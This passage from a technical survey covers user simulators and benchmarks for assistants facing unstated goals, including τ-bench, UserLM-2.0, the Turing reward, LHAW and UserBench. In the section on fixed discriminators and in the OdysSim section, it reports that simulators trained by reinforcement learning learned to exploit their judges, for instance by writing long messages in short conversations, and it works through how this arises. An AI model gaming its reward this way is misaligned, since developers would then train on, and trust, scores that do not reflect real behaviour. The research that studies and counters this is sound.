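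Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulated customers behaved identically. A task that the agent completes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably reached the hardest level through bad luck. On those tasks, any new group of customers would appear to do better. The 60% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only three tasks with five runs each.

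This problem affects comparisons between groups of people less, because the simulated results are the same for every group. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
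| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American English than with speakers of Standard American English, and a test with simulated customers would not have shown this difference. It remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 speakers of African American English were that old. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

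Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but averages can hide large errors. The agent's overall success rate with Indian participants was within four points of the 50% it achieved with simulated users, yet the ECE was as high as for young speakers of African American English. Errors that large can produce such a close average only if the simulation overestimated success in some cases and underestimated it in others.

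Changing the simulated customer's instructions made it match some groups better and others worse. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite phrases sparingly, the ECE improved by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American English, but worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

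Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who had caused the failure. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. People misunderstand instructions and carry out only part of them. An assistant that must work out unstated goals needs practice with such users, and careful simulated customers provide less of that practice.

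### Learning from the user's side of real chats

Developers train general language models to be helpful and thorough, which may be why instructions alone do not turn them into convincing customers. A fine-tuned simulator learns from messages that people wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues took real conversations from WildChat and trained a model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. For a conversation with user messages u, assistant replies a and a short description c of the user's aim, this kind of training maximises

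Σₜ log p(uₜ | c, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model gets better at predicting what a person would write next, including when a person would stop. But the formula doesn't measure whether the user has mentioned everything by the end.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) broke down the aims of 2,000 real WildChat conversations into one to seven points each and counted how many a simulator raised. They also ran three automatic detectors of simulated messages and counted a conversation as natural if at least one detector classified it as human. UserLM-8B raised 64.2% of the points and sounded natural in 50.2% of conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model told to act as a user, raised 79.7% of the points but sounded natural in only 10.2% of conversations.

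On τ-bench, by contrast, UserLM-8B had one of the lower scores for communication style and an overall index of 62.0. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on general chats, whereas a τ-bench customer must supply order numbers and follow detailed instructions. A simulator that resembles the people in its training data may not resemble customers in another setting.

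### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues add reinforcement learning to make a simulator finish its task without losing its human style. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the user's side of WildChat, as Naous and colleagues had done. The model, UserLM-2.0, then held new conversations with an assistant, and GRPO adjusted it according to this reward:

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

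Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of points that a judge finds in the simulator's messages. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator, a small model trained to separate real from simulated users, rates the conversation at least 50% likely to be real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after raising every point, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon, and 0 if it never does.

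Here is how the formula would score four simulated travellers whose aim has four points:

| Simulated conversation | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all four points over several messages, sounds human, then ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Raises two points, sounds human, then ends | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Lists all four points in one polished message, is detected, then ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |
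| Copies its instructions | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Only the judge receives the list of points. The simulator gets a deliberately abstract description, for example that the user is chatting with an assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon. If the simulator had the list, it could get full coverage by rewording it in one message, and all its conversations about that task would look alike.

The points on the judge's list are also general, because Gul and colleagues removed any details that a reader could not infer from the abstract description. For Ruth, a point might be "You want to state your price limit", with no mention of €110. The coverage score therefore measures whether the simulator raises the right topics, not whether it would stick to Ruth's exact budget, which a judge needs it to do if the hidden goal is to stay fixed throughout training. Anyone using UserLM-2.0 with detailed cards would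 have to test that separately.

### How a simulator exploits a fixed discriminator

In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator once and did not update it after that. Within 75 training steps, the simulator obtained the highest possible naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in much shorter conversations, even though real users do not write like that.

An example with invented numbers explains why. If a discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, the best estimate it can make for a pattern of behaviour x is

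P(real | x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_sim(x))

where p_real and p_sim are the shares of real and simulated conversations with that pattern. Suppose that 1% of real conversations consist of two very long messages, and that the simulator initially produces this pattern 0.5% of the time. The discriminator gives it a probability of 0.01 / 0.015 = 0.67 of being real, so it earns the naturalness reward. GRPO makes the pattern more common until it appears in 60% of simulated conversations. The correct probability is now 0.01 / 0.61, or about 0.02, but the frozen discriminator still gives 0.67.

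Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its simulated examples come from the most recent 25 steps, so it learns to treat the overused pattern as evidence of a simulator and stops rewarding it. The other half come from earlier in training, which should keep the simulator from going back to patterns it overused before.

The researchers compared several ways of rewarding naturalness. A conversation in the table is valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the points and sounds natural.

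| Training of the simulator | Sounds natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real users only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language model scores naturalness from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language model picks the real conversation from two | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real conversations | 100.0% | 80.2% |

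A fixed discriminator was worse than no naturalness reward. The valid share for UserLM-2.0 is more than three times the 14.1% for Suh and colleagues' SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator. UserLM-2.0's share falls as tasks become more complex, from 91% with one point to 13% with seven.

The claim that UserLM-2.0 sounds more natural after reinforcement learning depends on a lenient test, which requires fooling only one of three detectors. Gul and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each simulator. The detector for UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, down from 25.3% for the imitation-only version. Real conversations averaged 96.4%. Retraining the discriminator removes the crudest tricks, but a detector trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations can still recognise them easily.

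UserLM-2.0 revealed its points at a pace closer to that of people than the other simulators Gul and colleagues plotted, which matters for training an assistant to ask questions. In real conversations of up to six user messages, people revealed 56% of their points in the first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed between 70% and 77%. However, UserLM-2.0 used 59 words for each point it raised, while people used 34.

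### The Turing reward

A person could answer the same question in many ways. If Ruth is asked which part of Lisbon she prefers, she might write "old town", "somewhere with history" or "not near the airport". A reward for matching one recorded answer would penalise the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, 2026) instead reward a reply that a judge cannot distinguish from the real person's.

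The judge, a large Qwen3.5 model, receives the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, when it is confident that the real reply is the human one, to 7, when it is confident that the simulated reply is. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge cannot decide, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. This cap removes the incentive to seem more human than a real person. Wang and colleagues had observed that behavior in early experiments and regarded it as a sign of exploitation.

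They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chats with assistants and on Reddit discussions, and compared it with versions trained to imitate people or rewarded for similarity to the real reply. Then 360 people tried to pick the real reply from pairs of one real and one simulated reply. A value of 50% in the table means they chose the simulated reply as often as the real one.

| Training | Chosen as real, chat | Chosen as real, Reddit |
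|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward was significantly better than both alternatives on chat, but no better than the similarity reward on Reddit. The 57% means that the simulated replies fitted participants' idea of a human reply slightly more often than the real ones did, not that they were better replies. Participants were often poor judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an automatic judge in the tests, was generally better at identifying the real reply.

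This success is hard to reconcile with the poor results Gul and colleagues got when they used a language model to judge naturalness. Their judge was smaller (9 billion parameters against 397 billion) and was given no earlier messages from the same person. It also assessed whole conversations, whereas the Turing judge assessed single replies. Any of these differences could explain the results, but neither team tested them separately. The Turing judge stays fixed during training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could learn to exploit its blind spots.

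Scoring single replies also doesn't test whether a simulator stays consistent across a conversation. During training, each reply follows a real conversation up to that point, so the simulator never has to continue from its own earlier messages. It could write convincing individual replies and still drop half its goal over five exchanges.

### OdysSim

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who also created the User-Sim Index, trained simulators on a much broader record of human behaviour in *ODYSSIM* (2026). They combined 62 public datasets, including chats with assistants, Reddit discussions, role-play and psychology experiments, into 21.4 million interactions. They started from Qwen3 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, because that training makes language models verbose and agreeable.

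Many of the conversations came without a description of the speakers. For each of these, a language model wrote a persona and goal from the first 60% of the messages, so that the description could not reveal how the conversation ended. Training a small model without these descriptions raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts human text, by 13%. After this stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each of 23 tasks and combined the specialists into one 8-billion-parameter model.

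On τ-bench, which was not part of its training, this model scored 93.2 for reaction, one of the six parts of the User-Sim Index. People scored 93.5, and the best simulator in the original comparison, GPT-5.1, scored 88.1. The reaction score counts words and phrases that signal emotion, accusation or a change of plan anywhere in the conversation. The OdysSim model therefore uses such language about as often as people do, but may not use it at the same moments, such as right after the agent makes a mistake.

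Zhou and colleagues also found that simulators trained by reinforcement learning with language-model judges learned to exploit the judges. They reduced the problem by adding detectors for the resulting patterns during training.

### What resemblance to people does not prove

A simulator can match people on average and still train an assistant to behave in ways that work worse with people. Suppose that half of real users answer an open question, such as "What kind of hotel would you like?", while 90% answer a choice between two options. A simulator instead answers 90% of open questions and 50% of choices. If an untrained assistant asks both kinds equally often, real and simulated users each answer 70% of its questions, so their overall rates match perfectly. Training the assistant to get answers from this simulator would teach it to ask only open questions. Its answer rate would then rise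 to 90% in simulation and fall to 50% with people.

To catch this, researchers would have to compare how people and simulated users respond to the same kind of question, and repeat the comparison after training has changed what the assistant asks. The User-Sim Index measures averages over whole conversations with one agent. The ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that test did not include new human conversations.

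Real conversations also contain little evidence about goals that users never stated. Gul and colleagues inferred each user's list of goals from the user's own messages, so the list omits any requirement that the person forgot, took for granted or had not yet worked out. A simulator trained to cover that list learns to pursue the goals people expressed. Participants in the two τ-bench studies, by contrast, received complete goals in writing, so they could misread an instruction but had no unformed preferences of their own to discover.

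A human-like communication style does not make a simulator's ratings reliable. In the comparison of 31 simulators, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings agreed best with people's, although its communication style was the least human among the general-purpose models. If a simulator reports its own satisfaction, those reports need a separate check. Only a test with people can show whether an assistant trained with a more human-like simulator serves them better.

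Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to check simulated results without having people repeat every task. Researchers can compare agents widely in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. If the researchers have used human conversations to improve the simulator, they should test it on conversations from different people.

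## Choosing or building a benchmark for unstated goals

To compare assistants, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring the results. Many benchmarks state the whole task at the start, and τ-bench mainly tests whether the agent carries out a customer's complete instructions. A benchmark for unstated goals has to withhold something important and measure how the assistant performs without it.

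Researchers make tasks with unstated goals in two ways. They can take a complete task with a known solution and remove part of the instructions, or they can give a simulated user a list of preferences and count how many the assistant draws out. Removing instructions makes it easier to check whether the missing detail matters, because researchers can run the same task with and without it.

### Removing information from a complete task

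*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) edits tasks from three existing benchmarks for agents. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools. A task may take the agent dozens of actions. *LHAW* sorts the information that can be removed from a task into four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent no longer knows | Example |
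|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when the work is finished | "Write the summary", with no length or reader |
| Constraint | Limits and rules | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget |
| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset" |
| Context | Background, such as jargon or who is meant | "Send the report to the team" |

A language model first splits the instructions into short segments and gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is the damage a wrong value would do, and guessability is the agent's chance of recovering the right value without help. The two scores set the order in which segments are considered for removal:

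priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of an output file gets the highest priority, 1, if the task fails without it and the agent has no way to guess it. The name of an equally critical input file gets 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder's contents.

The language model then removes one or two segments or replaces them with vaguer wording. In one task, the user wants a spreadsheet header in sky blue and gives the colour code. The model can delete the colour, replace it with "a specific shade of blue", or replace it with "an appropriate color". On 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany, the test agent always failed 146 tasks after deletion and 173 after vague rewording. Pu and colleagues suggest that missing information is easier to notice than vague wording, which can lead an agent to make a confident wrong assumption.

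They used deletion for the released tasks, and deletion can produce odd sentences. The spreadsheet user also wanted all values centred, and after deletion the request reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". No user would write that, and the odd wording may alert the agent that something is missing. Anyone building a benchmark this way should have a person read the edited instructions.

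In the last step, Pu and colleagues check whether the missing information matters. They have agents attempt each edited task several times, then sort the tasks by the results.

| What happens without the detail | Class | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Every run fails | Outcome-critical | 121 |
| Some runs succeed, but runs end differently | Divergent | 94 |
| Runs reliably succeed | Benign | 70 |

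They discard edits that create a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent has nothing to ask about, but its answer no longer matches the original solution. The remaining 285 tasks include benign ones to show whether an agent asks unnecessary questions.

Whether a detail is critical also depends on the agent. On the 31 outcome-critical tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. One agent may work out from the code what another has to be told, so the classes need rechecking for each new generation of models.

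### What the answers were worth

In the main experiment, agents could use a tool called ask_user to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1. The simulated user knew the complete instructions but could reveal only the removed parts. The agents' own instructions included a warning that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. This warning probably made them ask more often than they would in ordinary use.

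Pu and colleagues report the share of runs in which an agent asks, the average number of questions in those runs, and the gain per question. The gain per question is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. These are the results on the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, for models available by early 2026:

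| Model | Complete instructions | Detail missing | Detail missing, may ask | Runs with questions | Questions in those runs | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 | 0.17 |
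| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.15 |

Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three models had already solved, so those models score 100% with complete instructions. Asking questions recovered 43% to 67% of what each model lost when details were missing, even though the simulated user would have supplied the missing detail to any agent that asked for it. GPT-5.2 gained about as much as Claude Opus 4.5 but asked more than twice as many questions.

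The reported share of runs with questions seems too high for some models. Pu and colleagues report 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they also count 167 runs in which it asked something, which is 56% of 300 runs. Its gain per question fits the lower figure. The 73% may be the share of tasks on which at least one of the three runs included a question.

Questions helped most when the missing detail was critical to the outcome. On outcome-critical tasks from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 14% to about 75% with questions. On benign tasks, it fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks.

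Asking helped less on the other two benchmarks. The average success rate rose from 30% to 37% on TheAgentCompany and from 73% to 79% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and gained nothing.

The gain per question is hard to compare across benchmarks of different sizes. Doubling the number of tasks would leave the success rate about the same but double the number of questions the agent asks, so its gain per question would halve. The measure is also unreliable for agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest value in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but this comes from about 20 questions and four additional solved tasks.

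### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Questions interrupt the user and delay the work, and too many of them erode the user's trust. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was and observed how its behaviour changed on MCP-Atlas, but they did not measure the interruption, delay or loss of trust. The gain in this table is the rise in the share of checkpoints (intermediate results) that the agent reached.

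| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| A busy executive, to be disturbed only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| A supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent sensibly asked more questions when the task was outcome-critical and the supervisor was waiting (0.99 per run) than when the task was benign and the user was the executive (0.22 per run).

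The table also shows why an average gain per question can mislead. With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions than it asked the executive, and each of these added about 0.11 points. It asked the supervisor 80 more than that, and each added only about 0.03. A developer deciding whether an agent should ask more questions therefore needs to measure the gain from the additional questions alone.

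Pu and colleagues also had a language model check the questions for faults. It found badly formed questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, and in 45% of such runs for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault was putting several questions into one. GPT-5.2 also asked too much in 38% of these runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 8%.

Asking too few questions and asking about the wrong thing were both more common in failed runs. Across the five models, the judge found too few questions in 26% of all runs with questions and 48% of those that failed. For questions about the wrong thing, the shares were 41% and 58%. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but a hard task could also cause both the poor questions and the failure.

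Whether combining questions in one message is a fault depends on the user. A combined question interrupts the user only once, and LHAW's simulated user on MCP-Atlas answers every part it can. Ruth, the Lisbon traveller, reveals only one item per message, so she would leave part of the question unanswered. An agent can send fewer messages by combining questions, so a benchmark should state whether it counts messages or separate requests for information.

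### When an answer still helps

An agent that asks too late may already have done the wrong work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the LHAW tasks. They disabled the ask_user tool and supplied the missing detail themselves in a message beginning, for example, "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's ability to ask for it.

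They expected the value V of an answer at time t to have an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Suppose knowing the goal from the start would raise the success rate by 0.4. If three quarters of the actions so far depended on a guess about the goal, an answer from the user can now raise the success rate by at most 0.1. This calculation assumes the agent cannot undo its work, which is true of a sent email but often not of an edited file.

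The table gives success rates from 0 to 1 for two kinds of missing detail. Each task again counts as solved if one of three runs succeeds.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
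| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but no longer helped by 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. An answer about a missing input helped less at the start but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because an agent can find the input partly by exploring.

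In Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped considerably, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On MCP-Atlas, agents did succeed less often with an input at the 90% point than with none (0.25 against 0.33), but the difference is about two of 28 combinations of model and task. The evidence supports asking early, especially about the goal of a short task, but it does not show that a late answer usually does harm.

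Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, the strong evidence for asking about goals early comes from a different benchmark, MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, an answer about the goal made no clear difference at any point in the session.

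The share of sessions with questions is also much lower than in LHAW, where the same three models asked questions in 87%, 79% and 32% of sessions on TheAgentCompany. The agents received the same warning in both studies, so the difference may come from the choice of tasks, the software running the agents or the method of counting. Comparing a model's rate of asking across studies therefore requires checking all three.

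### IN3: an early list of missing details

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) presents IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a benchmark that lists the details missing from vague requests. GPT-4 generated most of the tasks and suggested missing details. People then corrected the suggestions and rated each detail's importance from 1 to 3. In the request "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is rated 3 because the assistant cannot search without it. The criteria for "best" are rated 2 because they only improve the match.

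The IN3 test set has 95 vague tasks, which are missing 350 details in total, and 13 clear tasks. The clear tasks should reveal whether an assistant asks needless questions, but there are too few of them. An assistant that called every task vague would be right 88% of the time. Qian and colleagues report that a model they trained on IN3 judged over 85% of tasks correctly, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise a complete request. A benchmark needs more clear tasks or a separate score for them.

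### UserBench: preferences revealed gradually and indirectly

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the preferences to a simulated traveller who needs some combination of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The paper describes more than 4,000 scenarios, but its table lists 3,122, with 471 for testing and 2,651 for training.

Each scenario imitates real users in three ways: the opening request is incomplete, preferences emerge one at a time, and the traveller expresses them indirectly. For instance, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule, and the assistant has to infer the preference. Qian and colleagues wrote 902 of these indirect expressions for 82 preferences.

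GPT-4o plays the traveller and follows rules about when to reveal its preferences. If the assistant asks a specific question about a preference the traveller has, the traveller answers indirectly. If the traveller has no such preference, it says so. If the question is too general, such as whether the traveller has any preferences for the car, the traveller asks the assistant to be more specific. After three messages in a row without a successful question, the traveller volunteers a randomly chosen preference. The conversation lasts at most 20 turns.

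The assistant can search for options, such as flights or hotels. Each search returns three options that satisfy all the preferences, ten that violate at least one, and five that are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. The cheapest of the three suitable options scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and the rest score 0. The final score is the average over everything the traveller needs. If the traveller needs only a flight and a hotel, an assistant that chooses the best flight and a suitable but more expensive hotel scores (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

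The following results date from July 2025 and are no guide to current models. The assistant could recommend only one option for each need.

| Model | Score | Preferences uncovered by asking | Preferences volunteered by the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 23.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 18.9% | 12.9% |
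| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 11.2% | 17.7% |

No model uncovered even 30% of the preferences by asking. The scores look even worse compared with guessing. An assistant that completed every search, discarded the five absurd options and chose at random among the other 13 would score 2.6 / 13 = 0.20 on average. DeepSeek-V3 barely exceeded this and Qwen3-8B scored below it. Qian and colleagues do not report this comparison, but without it a reader might mistake a score of 0.21 for evidence that the assistant understood a fifth of what the traveller wanted.

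In another version of the test, the assistant could recommend several options and was scored on the best one. GPT-4o's score more than doubled to 0.710, while the total share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. Claude 4 Sonnet learned 42% but scored lower, at 0.612. Qian and colleagues attribute the higher scores largely to guessing and covering many options. Researchers testing whether an assistant finds out what people want should therefore report the share of preferences it learns as well as its final score.

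The standard settings do not penalize extra turns or wrong recommendations. In a separate analysis, Qian and colleagues weight a suitable recommendation by 1 / (i + 1), where i is the turn on which it first appears. Qwen3-8B moves slightly ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet on this measure, 0.039 to 0.038, because its few successes came early. The weighting rewards quick guesses as well as efficient questions.

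The travellers in UserBench express their preferences indirectly, but those preferences are fixed from the start. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an assistant can help someone like the essay writer, whose goal is not yet formed.

### Constraints that no user would state

An agent can discover some requirements only by exploring its environment. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter test this on a simulated iPhone, with tasks that include the request to delete old documents. They don't let the agent ask the user anything, because they want to represent background tasks in which interruptions are unwelcome.

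In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone is set to stereo, with the sound balance shifted towards the right ear. The agent passes only if it meets four criteria:

- It connects the colleague's AirPods.
- It switches the phone to mono, so that each earbud carries the full sound.
- It centres the balance.
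- It leaves the podcast playing, although switching to mono pauses it.

An agent that only connects the AirPods meets two of the four criteria, because the podcast keeps playing. It does what the user literally asked, but one of the two listeners will hear the podcast poorly. The agent could have found the problem by checking the sound settings.

Partial credit can make such failures look minor. GPT-OSS-20B met 44.5% of the criteria in the average scenario but met all of them in only 9.8% of scenarios. Half credit may be reasonable for badly balanced headphones, but not for an agent that frees up space and destroys the only copy of a file. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter therefore use the share of scenarios in which all criteria are met as their main result.

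One analysis covered 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the necessary information. Agents often acted without checking things such as the calendar or existing settings. In other cases, they turned on a main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. Training an assistant to ask more questions would not necessarily correct these mistakes.

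Scores also did not improve steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter may have affected this order by having a language model revise the scenarios until one of several leading models failed. And because agents cannot ask questions, the benchmark gives no credit for checking with the user before deleting anything, which is the safest response to some requests.

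### Ten questions or two

The choice of measure can determine which assistant a benchmark ranks higher. Ruth's card has four requirements: the type of hotel, the price, a lift or a ground-floor room, and late check-in. Suppose the card no longer limits the conversation to five exchanges. A thorough assistant asks ten questions, four about these requirements and six about breakfast, the view and other things she does not care about. It books a suitable room. A brief assistant asks only about the type of hotel and the price. The guesthouse it books happens to allow late check-in, but the room is on the third floor and there is no lift.

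*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of coding and database agents, uses a measure called Ask-F1 to balance asking too much against asking too little. Precision P is the share of questions that address a missing detail, and recall R is the share of missing details that the questions address. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The measure is high only if both parts are high, so an assistant cannot raise it by asking about everything. This is how the two assistants compare, assuming that an assistant that never asked would have met one of Ruth's requirements by luck:

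| Measure | Ten questions | Two questions | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | Ten |
| Precision | 4/10 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 | Two |
| Ask-F1 | 0.57 | 0.67 | Two |
| All requirements met | 1 | 0 | Ten |
| Share of requirements met | 1.00 | 0.75 | Ten |
| Gain in that share per question | 0.075 | 0.25 | Two |

Ask-F1 gives a higher score to the assistant whose booking Ruth cannot use, because it weights all details equally. The lift matters more to Ruth than a €10 difference in price. Adding importance levels like those in IN3 would help, as would reporting Ask-F1 alongside task success.

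If a benchmark subtracts a penalty c for each question, which assistant ranks higher still depends on how the benchmark scores the booking. If only a fully suitable booking counts, the thorough assistant scores 1 − 10c and the brief one scores −2c, so the thorough one ranks higher when c is below 0.125. If each requirement is worth a quarter of a point, the brief assistant scores 0.75 − 2c and ranks higher once c exceeds about 0.03. At c = 0.05, the two scoring methods therefore rank the assistants in opposite orders.

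A small pilot for IN3 produced a similar reversal. Qian, He and colleagues gave three models ten tasks with 24 missing details in total. Seven of Mistral-7B's eight questions were useful, compared with 16 of GPT-4's 24, so Mistral-7B had the higher precision. But if each useful question addressed a different detail, Mistral-7B covered only 29% of the missing details and GPT-4 covered 67%. GPT-4 would then have the higher Ask-F1, 0.67 to 0.44, because it asked more questions and most of the additional ones were useful.

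### A checklist for judging a benchmark

To find out whether a missing detail changes the outcome, evaluators can run the assistants several times with the complete instructions and several times with the incomplete ones. In Gulati and colleagues' sample from MCP-Atlas, agents solved 12% of the tasks with a missing constraint, whether or not they knew the constraint from the start. Those tasks cannot show whether a user's answer to a clarifying question helps. For preferences, evaluators should also check that different preferences lead to different correct choices, and calculate the expected score from random guessing.

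**Can the assistant infer the detail without asking?** One way to check is to have a person attempt the incomplete task with the same files and tools but no user to ask. One edited LHAW task names an attendance file and a list of salary rates and requests a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The edit removed the instruction to calculate earnings, and the expected question is which calculation to perform. Most people could work that out from the column heading. Such a task can help detect needless questions, but the benchmark should not penalise an assistant for not asking.

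**Does needless asking lower the score?** One way to check is to test an assistant that asks about everything on a prepared list. If it scores highest, the benchmark rewards asking questions whether or not they are needed. The benchmark should also include enough complete requests to show whether an assistant can start work without asking.

| Benchmark | Evidence that the detail matters | Inference without asking | Needless questions |
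|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW | Repeated runs without the detail | Benign tasks identify it | Counted, but not deducted from success |
| IN3 | Importance levels set by people | Not tested separately | 13 clear tasks |
| UserBench | Options that violate a preference score 0 | The traveller's hints require it, but guessing can also succeed | No deduction, 20 turns at most |
| Implicit Intelligence | Criteria agreed by reviewers | Always required | Asking is impossible |
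| HiL-Bench | People validated the missing details | Some gaps appear only as the work proceeds | Lower Ask-F1 |

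## Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows it

A benchmark can show that an assistant's questions led to better results, but training also needs a score for each question. One solution is to simulate how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, then give that reply the average score of its continuations.

### A question judged by the answers it leads to

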